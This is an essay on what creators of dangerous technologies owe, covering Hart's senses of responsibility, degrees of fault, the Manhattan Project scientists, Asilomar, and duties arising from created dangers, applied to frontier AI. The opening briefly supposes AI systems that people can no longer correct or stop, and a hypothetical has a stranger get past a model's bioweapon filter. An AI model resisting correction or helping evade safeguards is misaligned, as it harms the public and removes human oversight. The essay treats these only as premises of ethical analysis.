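# What the Creators of Dangerous Technologies Owe: Role Responsibility, Special Obligations and Frontier AI

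## In what different senses can a creator be responsible?

Moral philosophers, lawyers and policymakers discuss the common claim that people who create a dangerous technology owe more to those it may harm than ordinary citizens do. Critics have made this claim about chemists, nuclear physicists and genetic engineers, and now make it about frontier developers, the companies and projects that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of control.

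Frontier AI differs from most earlier cases in that some of the people who build it say it could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many academic researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They usually argue that developers may build systems more capable than people at most tasks before anyone knows how to give those systems reliable goals, and that people might then be unable to correct or stop them. A related worry is that a malicious person could use such a system to make a weapon of unprecedented reach. Other researchers, notably the computer scientist Yann LeCun, reject the argument because they think present methods will not lead to such systems or that engineers will be able to control whatever they build.

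If a company believes such a warning, what it owes depends partly on what "responsible" means. The word has at least four senses, and people arguing about AI can switch from one to another without anyone noticing.

### Hart's sea captain

Discussions of responsibility usually start with a postscript that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote for his book *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). It opens with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer 2014), a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, goes through the story phrase by phrase. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought him insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always said that the winter storms were responsible.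 A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

*Role responsibility* covers the duties that go with a position, such as a captain's duty for the safety of a ship. Hart used "role" broadly, so that if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. He tentatively suggested that people keep the word "responsibility" for fairly complex duties that need care over a long period. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, but it would be odd to call it one of his responsibilities. A captain has his responsibilities before any storm arrives, and has them even if the ship comes home safely.

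*Causal responsibility* is having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. Storms and faulty gaskets can have it. Hart pointed out that verb tense can mark the difference in English when we speak of a living person. We say that he *was* responsible for the wreck when we mean that he caused it, and that he *is* responsible when we mean that he must answer for it.

When the doctors called the captain responsible for his actions, they meant that he had *capacity responsibility*, the powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control that a person needs in order to be answerable for his conduct. A sane captain has these powers on every voyage, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) identifies two such powers at the core of Hart's book, the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct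 one's own behaviour.

Finally, *liability responsibility* means being properly subject to blame, punishment or a duty to compensate. It can be legal or moral, and a person can have one kind without the other. A court may order someone to pay even if no one would blame them, and a person who broke no law may still deserve blame.

Boxer thinks Hart defined roles too narrowly. She argues that every sane adult has a lifelong duty to keep their own conduct within moral bounds, and that this duty has all the features Hart attributed to a responsibility, so "moral agent" should count as a role too. She may be right about the word, but Hart's narrower usage is better for working out what creators owe, because a role that everybody holds cannot explain why a developer should owe more than its neighbours.

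### Duties ahead and blame behind

Role responsibility concerns what someone ought to see to, while blame concerns what they have already done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility, and notes that the question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about either. The phrase "moral responsibility" is also used in both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine is stating an obligation, while philosophers mostly use the phrase for a person's accountability for what he has done. "AI companies are morally responsible for what their models do" may therefore mean that the companies should take care now, which can be true even if their models have never hurt anyone, or that they deserve blame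 for harm already done.

The two directions are still connected. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. When the host asks who is responsible, she wants to know whom to blame, and perhaps whom to ask for money, rather than how the vase broke. A person who neglects a duty can be to blame for the result, and, as Tognazzini adds, the result can then create new duties, such as the careless guest's duty to replace the vase.

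Moral philosophers also sort duties by who has them and why. A *general duty* is one that every person owes to every other simply as a person, such as the duty not to injure people without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls these natural duties and contrasts them with special obligations, which we owe only to some people, such as friends, family, colleagues and people we have made promises to. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, thinks it doesn't matter whether we use the word "duty" or "obligation".

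That contrast needs adjusting for dangerous technologies. If the makers of something that could kill anyone on Earth have an extra duty to keep it safe, they owe that duty to everyone, not just to "some people". *The Scope of the Objective Agent-Relative* supplies a better test, by which natural duties hold regardless of a person's status or past actions, while special obligations depend on one or the other. A *special obligation* is a duty that someone has because of a past act, a promise, a role or a relationship, and that others equally able to act do not share. Jeske says that an account of special relationships should exclude simple causal proximity, so a passer-by who happens to be closest to a drowning child has a general duty to help, while a lifeguard has a special obligation as well.

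### From four senses to six

In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), the philosopher Nicole Vincent adds virtue responsibility and outcome responsibility to Hart's four concepts.

Virtue responsibility is the quality we praise when we call somebody a responsible person. Hart noticed it, since the captain in his example behaved irresponsibly, but he treated it as an offshoot of role responsibility. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, separates it from capacity using two imaginary children. Jane is eight, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her brother. She has the virtue, although she doesn't yet have the full capacities of a responsible person. John is seventeen and has those capacities, but he behaves irresponsibly, skipping school and leaving his room a mess. His parents are angry with him because he could do better. On Vincent's account, the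 virtue requires an earnest willingness to do the right thing and a history of acting on it. An AI company that presents itself as the responsible one in its industry is claiming this virtue. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't settle what the company's duties are or who should be liable if something goes wrong.

A person has outcome responsibility when they are answerable for something that has already happened. Vincent distinguishes this from liability, which she takes to concern the burdens a person should now bear. For example, a driver may be to blame for a crash even though his insurer pays for it.

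Vincent's larger contribution is an account of how the concepts depend on each other. Capacity shapes role, because we may expect more of a more capable person (though the legal theorist Peter Cane traces institutional roles to authority and power instead). Causal and role responsibility together yield outcome responsibility. Any shipwreck has many causes, and we use the duties people had beforehand to decide whose contribution to single out. Outcome responsibility, adjusted for virtue, then determines how heavy a burden someone should bear. At several of these steps, people have to set norms about which incapacities excuse, which duties go with which position, and which burdens are fair. Two observers who set these norms differently can agree about every fact of a disaster and still disagree about responsibility. This will happen often in a new industry with few settled duties.

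### The extension to AI

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reworks Hart's scheme for cases in which a machine stands between the people and the harm. It breaks down the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a collision, so an investigator can hold a firm responsible for skipping a test without yet holding it responsible for the deaths that followed.

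They leave capacity out of their scheme because they take it for granted in the people concerned. Following the philosopher Gary Watson, they divide moral responsibility into two kinds. An occurrence is *attributable* to an actor that was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Such an actor owes an explanation. The actor is *accountable*, and deserves blame, only if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally expect of one another.

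On Porter and colleagues' view, AI systems can be causes and can have tasks, but they cannot have duties or deserve blame, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. A company therefore cannot transfer its responsibility to its model. Porter and colleagues do count companies as moral agents, and they recognise the objection that if a machine lacks the psychology for moral agency, so does a corporation considered as something over and above its members. They respond by treating a company's agency as reducible to that of its people, who can understand and choose. This is a thin notion of corporate agency, but it is enough to allow a firm to be blamed.

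Porter and colleagues also map how the senses depend on one another. Causal responsibility is necessary for legal liability and for attributability. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that UNESCO had overlooked this. Its recommendation on AI ethics holds that responsibility and liability "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors corresponding to their role", as though holding a role were enough to deserve blame. But a system can cause harm when no role-holder has done anything wrong.

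*What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same senses to safety-critical systems, notes an exception on the causal side. An actor can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, as employers commonly do for their employees' torts (civil wrongs). The paper also lists ways in which role responsibilities go wrong: nobody assigns them, two parties receive the same one, or no one tells the holder. Porter and colleagues allow for the first of these, since an actor who was never assigned a duty can still be blamed for falling below the general standard of care.

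### Degrees of fault

Culpability, the degree to which someone deserves blame, depends on what that person knew, intended and could have done. Intending harm is the most culpable, followed by recklessness and then negligence. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, takes her definitions of the last two from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Recklessness* is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk to oneself or others, and *negligence* is creating such a risk "unknowingly but faultily".

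Douglas gives the example of a man who burns the brush off his field in a dry summer. If it never occurs to him that the fire might spread, he is negligent. If he sees the danger, decides not to care and lights the fire anyway, he is reckless, though the harm to his neighbours is the same in both cases.

Both definitions require the risk to be unreasonable. Someone who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital and someone who speeds for fun both put pedestrians at risk, but only the second is reckless. Feinberg's definition of negligence covers more than absent-mindedness. It includes people who weigh a risk but misjudge it through haste, wilful blindness to its size, or the conscientious use of bad judgment. A laboratory that commissioned a risk assessment and believed a foolish answer could be negligent in this sense.

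The hard part is deciding how much foresight to demand. Courts and moralists usually ask what a reasonable person would have noticed in the circumstances. Douglas thinks this is easier to settle for scientists than for most people, because scientists belong to close-knit communities that discuss the implications of their work in print. The same seems to hold for a company whose staff publish papers on how its products might do harm.

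According to *The Fault of Not Knowing*, many criminal theorists treat awareness as the important distinction, separating intentional, knowing and reckless conduct from inadvertent negligence. A person who was not even negligent is not at fault, though the law sometimes imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one caused even if one took reasonable care.

### A company, a filter and a stranger

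An invented case can illustrate these senses together. A company trains a model that can guide an untrained person through making a deadly pathogen. It adds a filter to block such requests and starts selling the model. Someone with no tie to the company gets past the filter, follows the model's advice and kills thousands of people. Is the company responsible?

The stranger acted intentionally, and no one doubts his guilt. The company's responsibility depends on facts not yet given. Suppose it had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent this kind of misuse, and consider three versions of how the filter failed.

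| Sense of "the company is responsible" | It knew of the weakness and released anyway | It missed the weakness through careless testing | No reasonable test would have found the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | True | True | True |
| Role | It had the duty and broke it | It had the duty and broke it | It had the duty and kept it |
| Capacity | True | True | True |
| Moral liability | True, for recklessness | True, for negligence | False |
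| Legal liability | Likely | Likely | Only under a strict rule |

In the causal row, the company's release of the model counts as a cause of the deaths, even though a murderer did the killing. Porter and colleagues use a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions. The set here includes the stranger's purpose, his materials, the model's advice and the failure of the filter. Without the advice, the other conditions would not be sufficient, so the release was a cause, though not necessarily the only or main one. Someone with a narrower notion of causation might hold that a free and deliberate crime cancels the contribution of whoever made it possible. They would enter "false" across the row, but would then have to explain how the company could be liable at all.

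The answers would change if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the company knew of the weakness, and the stranger got past the filter but threw the advice away and worked from a textbook. The company then caused none of the deaths. It still broke its duty and was just as reckless, but a victim's family suing for negligence would fail, because in common-law systems they must show that the breach caused their loss. Or suppose an engineer, in the course of her job, carelessly left the filter switched off. Her employer may have to pay damages for her mistake even if its managers did everything properly.

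Capacity is the least contentious of these senses. The company's staff could understand the test results and could have held the model back. If they had been unable to do either, we would doubt that the company was fit for its role. The model lacks this capacity in the sense that matters for blame, so "the AI did it" can be true as a causal statement without excusing anyone.

The role row depends on a duty that the case assumed. A statute, a contract or the company's own public promise might impose such a duty. If none of these exists, the dispute about creators is whether the company had more than the general duty of care that binds everyone.

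In the third version the company deserves no blame, but it chose to release the model and could foresee this kind of misuse, since it had built a filter against it. The deaths are therefore attributable to it in Porter and colleagues' sense, and the victims' families can fairly demand its reasons. A critic may accept all these facts and still call the company reckless, arguing that nobody should sell a model with that ability when a filter is the only protection against thousands of deaths. The critic and the company would then disagree about whether the release was a reasonable risk, however good the testing was.

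## What did earlier makers of dangerous technologies say they owed?

Scientists who helped build earlier dangerous technologies often wrote down what they thought they owed, and the nuclear physicists of the 1940s left the fullest record. Their statements do not settle what they owed. But these scientists gave most of the reasons critics now use to argue that frontier developers owe something extra, and we know what came of their decisions.

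### The Chicago physicists

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, the Manhattan Project (the American programme to build an atomic bomb) was close to finishing its first weapons. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on the bomb. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, and within nine days seven scientists under James Franck had finished a secret report.

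In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) gave three reasons for speaking up. First, they were citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Second, they understood the science and had thought for years about its political consequences, and they felt that this obliged them to offer suggestions. Third, they had helped develop nuclear power. They wrote that scientists in the past could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that they could not, because nuclear power was so much more dangerous than any earlier invention.

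The last reason concerns having made the technology, but on their account, making something brings a duty only when the danger is large enough. Franck and colleagues pointed out that the inventors of the aeroplane had also made something that killed a great many people, yet they did not blame those inventors. Franck and colleagues' first reason depended on secrecy. Once the newspapers had reported Hiroshima, everyone knew that the danger existed, although the physicists still understood it better than most.

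They accepted a duty to warn and advise but claimed no authority over policy. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against nuclear arms. Without an agreement, they expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, so their claim to special knowledge was justified at least on this point.

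The government's four senior scientific advisers, including Compton, answered within days that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They agreed that scientists were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the matter, but said this gave them no special competence in political or military problems. The other group of physicists had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact.

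Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though protest might have cost those Germans their lives or liberty. He wrote that scientists in America risked only their superiors' displeasure. He added that the public's ignorance "increases our responsibility", since only those who had worked on atomic power could form an opinion about it.

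Szilard argues from a general duty to speak, which applies to anyone who knows enough and would sacrifice little by speaking. Very few people met those conditions, but they didn't have to be creators. A secretary who had typed the right memoranda would also have known enough to protest, and by Szilard's reasoning she should have done so.

Szilard (1945) and sixty-nine colleagues signed the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan, knowing them, had refused. The petition also argued, on a different ground, that the United States had an "obligation of restraint" because it was ahead in atomic power. A critic could say the same of whichever AI company is ahead, though the signers were thinking of a nation's military strength.

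Neither document changed the decision, and the Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August without a prior demonstration. Officials inked sentences out of the Franck Report before it was published in 1946. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists in the same archive file that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. If he is right, Szilard had underestimated the consequences of signing. Vaughn (2019) credits the petition with opening a wider debate about nuclear war. After the war, many of the scientists campaigned in public and helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, but nations never established the international control that Franck's committee most wanted.

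### Two who withdrew

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on theories of communication and control during the Second World War. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused and published his reply. Scholars had traditionally given information to any serious enquirer, but Wiener (1947) argued in *A Scientist Rebels* that after Hiroshima nobody could assume this was innocent. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to care who received his ideas.

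Wiener based his refusal on the causal part he would play. The same reason would apply to a lorry driver asked to deliver the missiles, and Wiener's being a scientist mattered only because it gave him something to withhold. His refusal also depended on his prediction that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. That prediction was too strong, since within a decade armies were using guided missiles to defend cities against bombers.

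Wiener admitted that his protest was a formality, because the company could get the paper from the government. A few months later, the socialist journalist James Fenwick (1947) made the same point in *Pure Science*, calling the refusal honourable but of limited utility. Wiener did achieve publicity. He was glad that the paper was hard to obtain, because this gave him an occasion to raise the question, and he sent his letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves. According to The New York Review of Books, he resolved after the bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time helping the public understand the new technologies. The second commitment looks more like a creator's duty than the first, because he had helped to found the field he was warning about.

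The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In March 1944, he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat decided he no longer had a reason to be there, so he left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

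On this view, the German threat justified work that would otherwise have been wrong, but only while the threat lasted. Franck and colleagues, like Szilard, used the same premise to explain why people who had started the project were reluctant to see the bomb used. Only Rotblat concluded that he should stop work. Most of the colleagues who shared his worries told him they stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

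Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and it could not serve as a warning to others. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and although its main charges did not hold up when examined, their chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had more effect later, when he moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

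In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. The obligation here comes from the scientist's professional role. In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) held that scientists had come to stand towards humanity somewhat as doctors stand towards patients, whose lives are in their hands. He endorsed a pledge that American students had written, in which graduates promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. He also wanted national academies to set up committees to review research for long-term harm, as hospital committees already did for patients.

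Rotblat claimed little more for the pledge than that it had symbolic value and could encourage young scientists to think. Its wording is also narrow, because it covers only intended harm. A developer who hopes to cure diseases and accepts some chance of catastrophe does not intend harm, and could take the pledge in good conscience.

Rotblat quoted the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of Pugwash, to explain why scientists owe more than other people. Atiyah's first reason was that "if you create something, you should be concerned with the consequences." He thought this was as true of making discoveries as of having children. His other reasons were that scientists understand the technical problems better than politicians or ordinary citizens, can help to solve them, can warn of dangers to come, and belong to an international community that can take a global view. These four would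 apply to a well-informed scientist who had created nothing, so only the first applies specifically to makers, and Atiyah asserted it without much argument.

### A pause at Asilomar

The atomic scientists mostly spoke up after they had built the weapon or nearly built it. Molecular biologists in the 1970s had the chance to act earlier. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until someone had assessed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

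In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants agreed not to do a few experiments that were too dangerous for any containment then available. They also made the head of each laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before work began.

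Berg and his colleagues acted mainly because they were about to create the hazard and understood it best. They also had some self-interest, because a voluntary system might prevent legislation, and lawyers at the Asilomar meeting warned that anyone injured by an escaped organism could sue. James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at the meeting that the restrictions were no longer worthwhile.

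Asilomar changed more than any of the physicists' protests did. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's conclusions into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists succeeded partly because they could stop their own experiments, whereas the Chicago physicists could only petition an army that already had the bomb. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of the research at Harvard and MIT. The federal guidelines applied only to laboratories that took federal money, so private companies followed them by choice.

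### Two who refused

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist at Harvard, denied that scientists had any such duties. In 1947 he wrote that understanding nature takes everything we have, so anyone who attempts it "can dare to accept no handicaps". J. Robert Oppenheimer, his former student and the wartime director of Los Alamos, said that same year that physicists had "known sin". Bridgman, who had also worked for the Manhattan Project, told *Time* magazine that if anybody should feel guilty, it was God, who "put the facts there".

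Bridgman's argument that God supplied the facts about uranium does not excuse the people who built the factories that separated its isotopes, because makers are answerable for what they add to the facts. He had better arguments, and Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, distinguishes three ways to read him. The first is that knowledge outweighs every other value, which Jalloh thinks is plainly untenable. The second is that science would stop working if scientists had to answer for its results, and that its benefits exceed the harm done by leaving it alone. Jalloh prefers the third, that only the values of science itself should count in investigating and judging theories. He defends this reading against Douglas, who holds that scientists keep the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent. But he accepts her point that physicists had good reason to ask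 whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere.

The third reading is the most defensible and would excuse the least. On this reading, a physicist should ignore politics when she decides whether a measurement is sound. That doesn't settle whether she should help build a bomb, much less whether a company should release a product. The second reading could excuse more, but its claim about benefits is an uncertain prediction about science as a whole. Somebody could accept it and still reject a particular project that risked millions of lives.

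Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, refused on different grounds. In "Back to the Laboratories" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, March 1950), he wrote that scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and how those laws can serve human purposes. He held that the American people and their elected representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and whether or how to use it.

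Teller's principle has considerable merit. Nobody had elected the physicists, and a democracy should not leave its weapons policy to technical experts. Franck and colleagues had similarly urged that the country's highest political leaders make the decision. The principle rules out scientists imposing their own decision, but it gives them no reason to withhold advice.

A division of labour can also excuse people from duties. In Douglas's example, a defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, because the legal system gives others the job of uncovering them. The excuse holds only if those others have the knowledge and power to do their part, since otherwise the work goes undone.

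By this test, the public in Teller's case was in a poor position. The debate over the hydrogen bomb ran from October 1949 to January 1950, largely in secret. In October Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who sat on the government's main scientific advisory committee, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but the public could not read their report. Teller's article appeared after Truman announced his decision at the end of January. Congress and the president did have the power to decide, but they relied on scientists for their facts, and Teller himself was lobbying them. The magazine editor who introduced Teller's *Should the Scientist Be King?* wrote that no scientist of the century had been more involved in politics.

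In July 1945, when Szilard asked for his support, Teller replied that the accident of having worked out the bomb should not give scientists a voice in its use. He said that responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, which could happen only if the facts were made known. On that view, a creator who hands over the decision still owes the public the information needed to make it. A frontier developer that says elected governments should decide how far AI goes would meet Teller's condition only if officials could see its test results and had the power to stop the work.

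Bridgman does no better by the same test. In a passage collected by Today in Science History, he grants that scientists can appreciate certain aspects of the relation between science and society "better than anyone else". If the scientist does not insist on them, he adds, no one else will. He was arguing for a society that protects science, but the admission also undermines his refusal, because it means outsiders cannot do the other part of the job without scientists' help.

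### Official statements change sides

For much of the twentieth century, many scientists saw responsibility for the effects of research as a threat to their freedom. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953), founded in Britain in 1940, required new members to assent formally to five propositions about science. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) traces a change from the dominant postwar view, which set freedom against social responsibility, to more recent official statements that make social responsibility a condition of the freedom to do research. The recent statements also call for scientists to benefit humanity, beyond treating experimental subjects properly and reporting their results.

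The statutes of the International Council for Science had concentrated on protecting scientific freedom, but in 2011 its general assembly recognised that social responsibilities must accompany that freedom (*Responsibilities of scientists underlined by scientific community*, 2011). A 2017 statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science affirmed what Aiello (2017) calls the "critical link" between freedom and responsibility. The International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021) is more detailed, stating that researchers must consider whether others could put their findings to harmful use, act to mitigate hazardous uses, and point out the risks of emerging technologies.

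Institutions have become willing to endorse a position that individual scientists reached much earlier. Franck's committee could have endorsed most of the 2021 list, but it based its members' duties on an unusual danger that they had made and few others knew about. The newer statements base these duties on the role of scientist, so they apply to everyone who does research, however harmless.

It is less clear that the change has altered what anyone does. Douglas observes that much of the system for overseeing research dates from the older view. The International Science Council finds no internationally agreed standards for research that is privately funded or done in the private sector, and it recommends developing them. This gap matters a great deal for AI because companies now train most frontier models.

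## Does creating a danger give its creator duties that others lack?

The atomic scientists gave several reasons for thinking they owed the public something extra, but most of these would have applied equally to any other well-informed person. Only the fact that they had helped create the danger set them apart. Philosophers have a test for whether a fact like that changes what someone owes.

Suppose a man at a bar knows that somebody has poisoned the drink of the woman beside him. He must warn her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a similar example, points out that anyone else who knew the same facts and could do the same things would have to warn her too. The man's seat and his knowledge merely allow him to carry out a duty that everybody has. A promise, by contrast, creates a special duty, which stays with one person even when others could carry it out equally well. If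 the man has promised a friend to remind the woman that she gave up alcohol for Lent, a stranger who overheard the promise does not share that duty.

When we apply the test to creators, "causal position" has to mean only what a person can do now, not what they did earlier. Otherwise only the creator could ever be in the creator's position, and every duty a creator had would count as special. Suppose the man at the bar accidentally knocked the poison into the glass, and a second customer saw it happen. Both can warn the woman without giving anything up. If the first man owes her more than the second does, it is because he created the danger.

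### Who has the duty, and to whom

A duty can be special because only some people have it, or because they owe it only to some people. A mother's duty to feed her child is special in both ways. The creator of a danger may owe a duty to everyone, and that duty would still be special because the creator's competitors would not share it.

The two standard objections to special obligations have less force against a duty to protect everybody from one's own product. What the philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls the distributive objection is that duties to family and compatriots favour insiders over strangers who may need help more. A duty owed to everybody does not favour insiders. The voluntarist objection is that people should not acquire extra burdens they did not choose. This is a serious problem for duties to parents or to a country of birth, since nobody chooses either, but companies choose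 to build models.

The strict voluntarist view that only promises and contracts create special obligations seems too strict. Its defender could answer that the company chose to build a model but never agreed to any duty that came with it. But few people think a motorist who knocks down a cyclist may drive on, even though she never agreed to any duty either.

### Douglas's case for ordinary duties

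The ordinary duties not to be reckless or negligent may be enough to cover creators, without any special duty. In her 2003 paper on scientists' moral responsibilities, Douglas argues that these duties already apply to scientists. As competent adults, scientists must consider the harm their work could do, including harm from any mistakes they make. She sees this as the same kind of responsibility a driver has to take care on the road. It is heavier for scientists only because they can do more damage and nearly always face unfamiliar situations.

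Anyone who wants to exempt scientists from these duties has to show that their role cancels them. Most roles, such as parenthood, add duties without removing any. A defence lawyer is an exception only because the courts give other people the job of uncovering crime, and science has no such structure. Scientists' professional duties include reporting data honestly, answering criticism, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students. These duties help produce knowledge, but none of them makes anyone else responsible for thinking about harm. Knowledge is also not valuable enough to override everything else, contrary to one reading of Percy Bridgman. Parents would not hand over their children for chemical testing, even though such tests might be the best way to learn what a substance does to people.

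Society could create the missing structure, but Douglas doubts that scientists would like it. They make risky choices throughout a project, when they adjust a method or interpret ambiguous data, and many of these choices never appear in the published report. A review board that approves a plan at the outset would miss them. Overseers who took over the whole responsibility would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to change it, leaving scientists almost no autonomy. Scientists can therefore either carry the responsibility or give up much of their autonomy. Douglas allows that they can share some of the responsibility, as they already do with ethics boards for research on human subjects.

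A frontier developer faces the same choice. If it wants to choose its own experiments and keep its methods secret, it cannot also say that worrying about the consequences is the government's job.

If the argument has a weak point, it is in the definitions. Douglas defines recklessness and negligence as ways of *creating* an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company tests a model with all reasonable care, releases it, and then learns of a danger that no test would have revealed. The company was neither reckless nor negligent when it created the risk. If it now does nothing, the definitions do not clearly cover its inaction, any more than they cover the inaction of a stranger who reads about the danger in a newspaper. Yet most people would expect the company to act.

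### The smouldering mattress

Lawyers have met this problem in more ordinary cases. A man named Miller, who was squatting in an empty house in England, fell asleep on a mattress while smoking and woke to find it smouldering. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he went into the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, and a jury convicted him of arson.

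In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, upheld the conviction of a man whose cigarette lit a mattress while he slept, and who walked away once he understood the danger. *A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) explains why the conviction was difficult to justify. A serious crime normally requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind at the same time, but Miller was asleep when the fire started and afterwards only failed to act. English law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act. Lord Diplock saw no reason to excuse someone who fails to take steps within his power against "a danger that one has oneself created". Miller could have called the fire brigade. As Ziff reads the judgment, he had to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger, but did not have to guarantee that no damage would follow.

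A passer-by who saw the smoke through a window would have committed no crime by walking on, even if he knew as much as Miller and could have got help as easily. Miller's duty is therefore special by the philosophers' test, at least in English criminal law.

American civil law has a similar rule in section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, whose work courts often follow. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct, must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. This applies even if the conduct was "not tortious", meaning not itself a civil wrong. Reviewing the rule for Jotwell, an online law journal, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the example of a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anybody knew it was dangerous. Once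 the danger becomes apparent, the doctor has to warn the patient.

Thirty-one American jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but courts often fail to mention it in cases where it would apply, according to Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*. Engstrom, reviewing a draft of the paper, reports that only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite the rule frequently. She suggests that lawyers may not know about it or may think it too open-ended. This record is good evidence that judges find the principle plausible, but weaker evidence that they are willing to accept its consequences.

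German criminal lawyers call the same idea *Ingerenz*, or prior dangerous conduct. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, a person who fails to prevent a harm can be guilty of causing it only if he had a legal duty to prevent it. Courts hold that such duties arise from family ties, tasks a person has taken on, and earlier conduct that created the danger.

German law requires everyone to help in an accident, but it places a heavier duty on a person who wrongfully created the danger. Anyone who fails to give reasonable and necessary assistance can go to prison for up to a year. Someone who wrongfully created the danger and then knowingly lets the victim die can be guilty of homicide.

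### The driver and the bystander

It is harder to say why creation should matter so much. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, imagine a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road. A driver could brake, and a bystander could pull him back. Neither made him step out, and both were going about their own business. American law requires the driver to take reasonable care to avoid him but doesn't require the bystander to help.

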